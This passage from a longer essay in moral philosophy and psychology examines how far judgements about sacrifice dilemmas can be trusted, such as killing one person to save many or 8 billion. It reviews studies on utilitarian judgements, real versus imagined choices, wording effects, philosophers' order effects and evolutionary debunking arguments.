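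Under section 35, a surgeon may have an excuse for killing the passenger if the surgeon's daughter is among the dying crew, but not for doing it to save 8 billion strangers. The excuse could apply if the asteroid were heading for Earth, because the surgeon's family or friends would then be among the people saved. The statute allows for the pressure people are under when someone they love is in danger, and the law doesn't recognise a larger number of strangers as adding to that pressure.

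English judges offer no excuse either, but Coleridge expected the Crown to show mercy where the law was too harsh. The Crown showed mercy to Dudley and Stephens, though they remained convicted murderers. Many German scholars would go further and accept an unwritten excuse for someone forced to choose between lives, which could cover Koch or the surgeon. The German parliament chose not to put this excuse in the criminal code in 1969, and the Federal Court of Justice has left open whether it exists.

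## How far can judgements about such unlikely cases be trusted?

Psychologists and philosophers usually ask people to treat every outcome in a sacrifice case as certain, whereas Germany's Constitutional Court refused to assume that anyone on the ground could know what was happening inside a hijacked aircraft. Psychologists use the answers to study how people think, while philosophers use them, along with their own reactions, as evidence about what is right. A flaw can make the answers unreliable for one purpose but not the other.

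### Do people who approve care about the greater good?

Psychologists usually call a judgement "utilitarian" when it favours killing one person to save more. If the label is accurate, people who make such judgements should also lean towards the rest of utilitarianism, according to which everyone should care about strangers abroad as much as about themselves. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this in four online studies of Americans, published as *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two things are unrelated.

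In the first study, 194 people judged four dilemmas, including the footbridge. Those who approved of the killing more often scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits (correlation 0.29) and were more lenient towards business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses (0.25). In the second, 283 people said how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who approved of sacrifice gave slightly less (−0.12), though this link was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. In the other two studies, approval was unrelated to the view that well-off people should help the poor abroad, or to answers on a set of dilemmas that included saving one's own mother or a peace negotiator.

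*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) then introduced a questionnaire that measures the two halves of utilitarianism separately. One is "impartial beneficence", which includes the view that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other is "instrumental harm", which includes the view that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The table gives the correlations among 282 Americans.

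| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 (not reliable) | 0.30 |
| Concern for others' feelings | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identifying with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Giving away an imaginary bonus | 0.40 | 0.03 (not reliable) |
| Approving of sacrifice in dilemmas | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The two halves were barely correlated in these people (0.14) but strongly correlated in a sample of 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy (0.75). The second figure is probably too high for philosophers in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited from centres known to lean towards or against utilitarianism.

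In the last row of the table, people with more impartial concern approved of sacrifice somewhat more, which does not fit well with the earlier studies. The researchers found this puzzling and wondered whether it mattered that they had now asked what "Adam" should do instead of what "you" should do. A simpler reason may be that one of the five statements about impartial beneficence is that failing to help someone is just as wrong as harming them. Anyone who believes that has given up a main objection to pushing.

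Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that people who are not utilitarians approve of killing one to save many because ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and lets people break some rules in an emergency. On this view, they are weighing reasons, as they do when they decide that a lie is justified, and have not adopted a theory. This is close to what a threshold deontologist would say. Kahane also shows that researchers have labelled answers carelessly. In one dilemma from the first widely used set, they counted approval of murdering an annoying architect as utilitarian. The same set included the transplant case, but researchers who study only the dilemmas that divide people leave it out because almost everyone rejects it. This helps explain why there is so much more evidence about the footbridge case than about the transplant case.

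The link with psychopathic traits is easy to exaggerate. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation between people, and the third of the four studies found no link. A moral view is also not false just because callous people support it. The studies do undermine the assumption that everyone who would push the man is a consequentialist, and it is the same mistake to assume this of everyone who approves of killing one person to save billions.

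### Do people believe the story?

Like the people in Ryazanov and colleagues' studies, the participants in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* did not fully believe the stories they read. Although the stories said that the outcomes "will" happen, participants mostly put the probabilities below 100 per cent, and their estimates correlated with their choices.

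Participants were also surer that the five would survive in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as pulling a lever, than in "personal" ones, such as pushing someone, and surer that the one would die in the personal dilemmas. Both differences make pushing seem likely to have worse results, so people may judge the switch and footbridge cases differently partly because they expect different outcomes. Causation could also run the other way, if people who dislike the idea of pushing a man then convince themselves that it wouldn't work.

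Utilitarians can use these doubts to explain why the surgeon's act seems so wrong. Suppose that each crew member has a 60 per cent chance of living if the surgeon operates and a 45 per cent chance otherwise, perhaps because a supply ship might arrive. Operating then saves 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 lives on average and kills one person, so even a surgeon who only counts lives should refuse. Real surgeons would usually be in a position like this, and they would also have to worry about discovery and about their own motives. A strong aversion to killing patients is therefore good for everyone. On this account, people still feel the aversion when a story removes the uncertainty, but the feeling is no evidence about the case as written.

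Doubts about whether the plan will work explain much of the reluctance to kill one person to save five, but very little of it when 8 billion lives are at stake. If the operation raised the chance of saving the Earth by the same 15 percentage points, it would save 1.2 billion lives on average. Someone who still refuses must have another reason, unless they think the plan has practically no chance of working.

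Another problem is that claims about large stakes are often false. The man in the Cat King case thought he had to kill one woman to save millions. In practice, someone convinced that one murder will save the world is probably mistaken, so a rule of never acting on that conviction would do well even by utilitarian standards. An asteroid threat is easier to verify than most because many observatories can check its path, but the surgeon's belief that only the passenger's organs could stop it would be doubtful.

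The main problem may be that the cases are so strange. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* gives two reasons why this might matter. Mental habits that work well in everyday life may fail in an unusual setting, or the setting may make people think in a way they normally do not. The article also describes evidence against this worry. Gold and colleagues rewrote the switch and footbridge cases so that the harm was the loss of a job, income or property, and people's answers to the two cases still differed in the usual way. Losing a job is easy to believe in, so the difference does not seem to depend on runaway trolleys.

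### Do people do what they say?

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) used mice to test a sacrifice case, since nobody can run a real one with human lives. Students at Ghent University first judged ten ordinary dilemmas online. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. They were told that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but not lethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Another 83 students only read a description of this scene and said what they would do. The machine gave no shocks, as the students learned afterwards.

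Sixteen per cent of the students in the laboratory let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34 per cent of those who imagined the situation. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what students said they would do with the imaginary mice, but not what the laboratory students did with the real ones. The answers did predict how much the laboratory students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them. None of the personality measures, including psychopathic traits, predicted the choice, so the students who redirected the shock do not seem to have done so out of callousness.

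However, the choice was less real than it looked. Students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure that no mouse would get a shock. Bostyn et al. report that allowing for this did not change their results, but it would be odd if people who expected no shock chose the same way as people who expected one. Pressing the button also resembles flipping the switch, so the experiment is better evidence about the pilot than about the surgeon. People also apply a weaker constraint to animals than to humans, as Kahane and Caviola found.

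Several researchers published criticisms. Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made such comparisons before. Bostyn and Roets (2019) responded to the worry about animals in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*. They noted that people's answers about the imaginary mice correlated with their answers to the ordinary dilemmas, as one would expect if both raise the same moral conflict.

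Bostyn and his colleagues have since replaced the mice with people. In the two studies in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real, though minor. Participants' answers to ordinary dilemmas now predicted their behaviour to some extent. The link was moderate according to the abstract, but Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Neither the distance between the participant and the people at risk nor the sex of those people made a reliable difference.

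After watching the first shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Some also thought that two people suffering together had each other for company, and some preferred to leave the matter to fate. These reasons are sensible for electric shocks but hardly apply to the asteroid case, where the victims die and so cannot take turns being harmed. They also show how much the usual cases leave out.

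Imagined answers are still useful despite the results with the mice. Bostyn told the Association for Psychological Science, for *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, that research on them is still crucial. The gap between imagined and real choices matters most to anyone who wants to predict what a crew would do. It matters less to a philosopher asking what the crew should do. If a pilot who had always said that one should push the asteroid froze at the controls, that would be evidence of fear, but it wouldn't help settle whether pushing was right.

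### How much depends on the wording and on who is listening?

A typical footbridge question describes what happens if the agent pushes and then asks whether pushing is appropriate. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, thought this description was incomplete. They gave 299 people one dilemma each. Some read the usual kind of text and answered yes or no. Others also read that the only way to save the one person was to do nothing, in which case the other five would die, and then chose between "Sacrifice one workman in order to save five workmen" and "Sacrifice five workmen in order to save one workman". The table shows how many chose to save the five.

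| How the one dies | Usual wording | Both options spelled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent uses a switch | 45% (35 of 77) | 90% (63 of 70) |
| The agent pushes | 10% (8 of 83) | 77% (53 of 69) |

Wording affected people's answers more than pushing did. Approval of pushing a man to his death rose from a tenth to more than three-quarters when the text described both options in full, although the number of lives at stake was the same. With the usual wording, people who approved of pushing took longer to answer than those who refused. When both options were described in full, people who chose to save the five were faster. Kusev and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from incomplete information and not from an emotion that people have to overcome.

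They describe the fuller text as free of bias and call saving the five the "rational" choice, but both descriptions are doubtful. Someone who refuses to push does not sacrifice five people to save one, because the man on the bridge was in no danger unless someone pushed him. Likewise, a surgeon who refuses to operate is not sacrificing the crew to save the passenger. The new wording treats letting people die as a kind of killing, which opponents of the act deny. Many participants may have agreed to the sacrifice because the question gave them no way to express their objection. The usual wording may be biased too, since it asks only whether the killing is acceptable.

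The experiment therefore can't show which answer is right, but it gives strong reason to be cautious about percentages. Whether a tenth, a half or three-quarters of people say they would push the man depends partly on how the question is worded. The comparison between cases is more reliable. Using a switch was more acceptable than pushing under either wording, as it was in all 42 countries in Awad and colleagues' survey.

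People may also give the answer that makes them look good. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports that refusing to kill does make people look good. In one study, 953 Americans read about a partner's view of a dilemma. In the sacrificial dilemmas, a partner who refused to kill scored 5.55 out of seven for morality and trustworthiness, against 4.37 for one who approved. Participants could then send the partner up to 30 cents, which the researchers doubled and the partner could partly return. They sent an average of 20 cents to a partner who had refused and 17 to one who had approved. Given the choice, 70 per cent would rather have played with the one who refused.

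The difference in money was small, and it came from a dilemma about killing laboratory assistants to find a vaccine, not from the footbridge dilemma, which the researchers suspect participants had seen too many times. The results were also different for family loyalty. Participants thought a partner who favoured helping a greater number of strangers over a relative was just as moral as one who favoured the relative, and sent them as much money. They expected that partner to be a better political leader but a worse friend and spouse.

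Everett and colleagues suggest that the reluctance to kill may be so common because people choose friends and allies who will not sacrifice them, so those who feel the reluctance do better. People trust those who refuse to kill because they expect to be safe with them, and being safe with one another is a large part of what a ban on killing is for. The explanation therefore does not show that the reluctance is only a way of advertising oneself, as a critic might claim. The researchers did not test stakes as large as a city, and someone who let 8 billion people die on principle would probably not seem the better friend.

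### Do philosophers do any better?

If ordinary people's answers are this unsteady, the judgement of people who have studied the cases for years might be a better guide. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about two of the cases in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 English-speaking philosophers answered.

| | Save the five | Let the five die | Gave another answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
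| Switch | 63% | 13% | about 24% |
| Footbridge | 22% | 56% | about 22% |

Philosophers thus make the same distinction as other people, and the gap between their two answers is wider than the average gap across the 42 countries that Awad and colleagues studied. Nearly a quarter gave another answer, such as that the question was unclear or that they were undecided, an option that visitors to Moral Machine did not have. In the 2009 survey, 68 per cent chose the switch and 8 per cent refused. Thomson's change of mind may have persuaded some philosophers between the two surveys, but the later one also covered a wider group, so the difference in results may mean little.

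Agreement among experts is good evidence only if their answers don't depend on irrelevant things, such as the order in which they see the cases. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. People who see the footbridge case before the switch case tend to treat the two more alike. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the others. It also changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers would have said they accepted because of the arguments for it.

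In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the effect by making some participants wait and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case. The effect was just as large. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with the trolley problem, had a settled opinion or were experts on the issue.

The difference between the two groups of philosophers is hard to defend as the result of learning from the first case. Thinking about the man on the bridge could reasonably make someone less happy about the switch, but by the end everyone had read both cases, so learning should have brought the groups to the same view. A better defence is that nobody settles a philosophical question by answering a questionnaire. Thomson published her cases, read objections to them for more than twenty years and then rejected her own verdict on the switch. That process can correct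 mistakes that a single reading cannot, although its participants began with the same unsteady reactions.

### Can the reluctance to kill be explained away?

Some consequentialists think that these weaknesses mostly affect judgements against killing. Greene argues that the emotional reaction in his dual-process model responds to things that do not matter morally. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues found that 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. In both cases the man dies and his body stops the trolley. It is hard to think of a moral reason why pushing him by hand should make so much difference.

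The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer gave an evolutionary explanation in 2005. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, so a strong aversion to violence at close range helped groups to survive. People did not evolve an aversion to throwing switches, because switches did not exist. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago or only recently, so if we set the aversion aside, we are left with the thought that one death is better than five.

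This argument depends on disputed psychology. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the evidence for two separate processes is weak. Greene's 2001 brain scans showed more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge than when they considered cases like the switch. But the scans did not show that people who said yes used different parts of the brain from people who said no. Researchers who infer how a person thinks from their answer also assume that there are only two ways of thinking, that each always leads to one particular answer, and that nobody makes a mistake. Without those assumptions, an even split between yes and no could come from people answering at random.

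The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that even if the psychology is right, it contributes little to the argument. No brain scan shows that physical force is morally irrelevant, so Greene and Singer have to judge that by the same kind of moral reflection they ask their opponents to distrust. Most people would agree with them about force, but not that it is irrelevant whether the agent needs the victim's body, and the trapdoor case does not test that.

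Singer's explanation is harder to apply to the organ version than to the footbridge. The surgeon could give the passenger an anaesthetic and let a machine operate at the press of a button. This would remove the violence at close range, but the act would hardly seem better. If people still object without that violence, Singer's explanation does not account for their objection. He could reply that cutting someone open is an ancient kind of harm even when a machine does it, but then the explanation begins to cover every killing that people object to.

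Evolutionary explanations also cast doubt on the judgement that one person should be killed to save many, since natural selection presumably gave people their wish to keep others alive and their feeling that more deaths are worse. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in 2012 that selection would favour care for relatives and allies, not equal care for everyone, so impartial concern must come from reason. Even if that is right, it defends only the impartial half of utilitarianism. In responses to the Oxford questionnaire, impartial concern was nearly independent, in most people, of the willingness to kill for a good result. Someone can care equally about every person on Earth and still conclude that nobody may be killed for their organs.

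People's approval of killing when the stakes are huge deserves the same suspicion. No one can picture 8 billion people. In an American survey in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People may have responded to the image of one oily bird instead of the number, and they may respond to the idea of the end of the world in much the same way. Their judgements of ratios give little reason to think they judge totals any better. Fear may also increase approval. Kahane and colleagues' participants approved of sacrifice more often when it would save their own lives too, and anyone who imagines an asteroid heading for Earth is imagining their own death and their family's. Absolutists can argue that people talk themselves into murder when they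 feel this kind of fear.

The two kinds of error do not cancel out, however. If people fail to feel the difference between a million deaths and 8 billion, they probably give the larger number too little weight, so correcting the mistake would strengthen the case for killing the passenger. The philosopher John Broome has argued that we should rely on theory rather than intuition when numbers are very large, and any theory that counts lives will give great weight to 8 billion of them. Fear for oneself does push the other way, but we can remove it by supposing that the asteroid threatens another planet, with 8 billion strangers on it. Most people would probably still think that the surgeon had a far stronger reason to operate than in the case of the five. Researchers could easily test that version, and they would learn more from it than from another study of the footbridge case.
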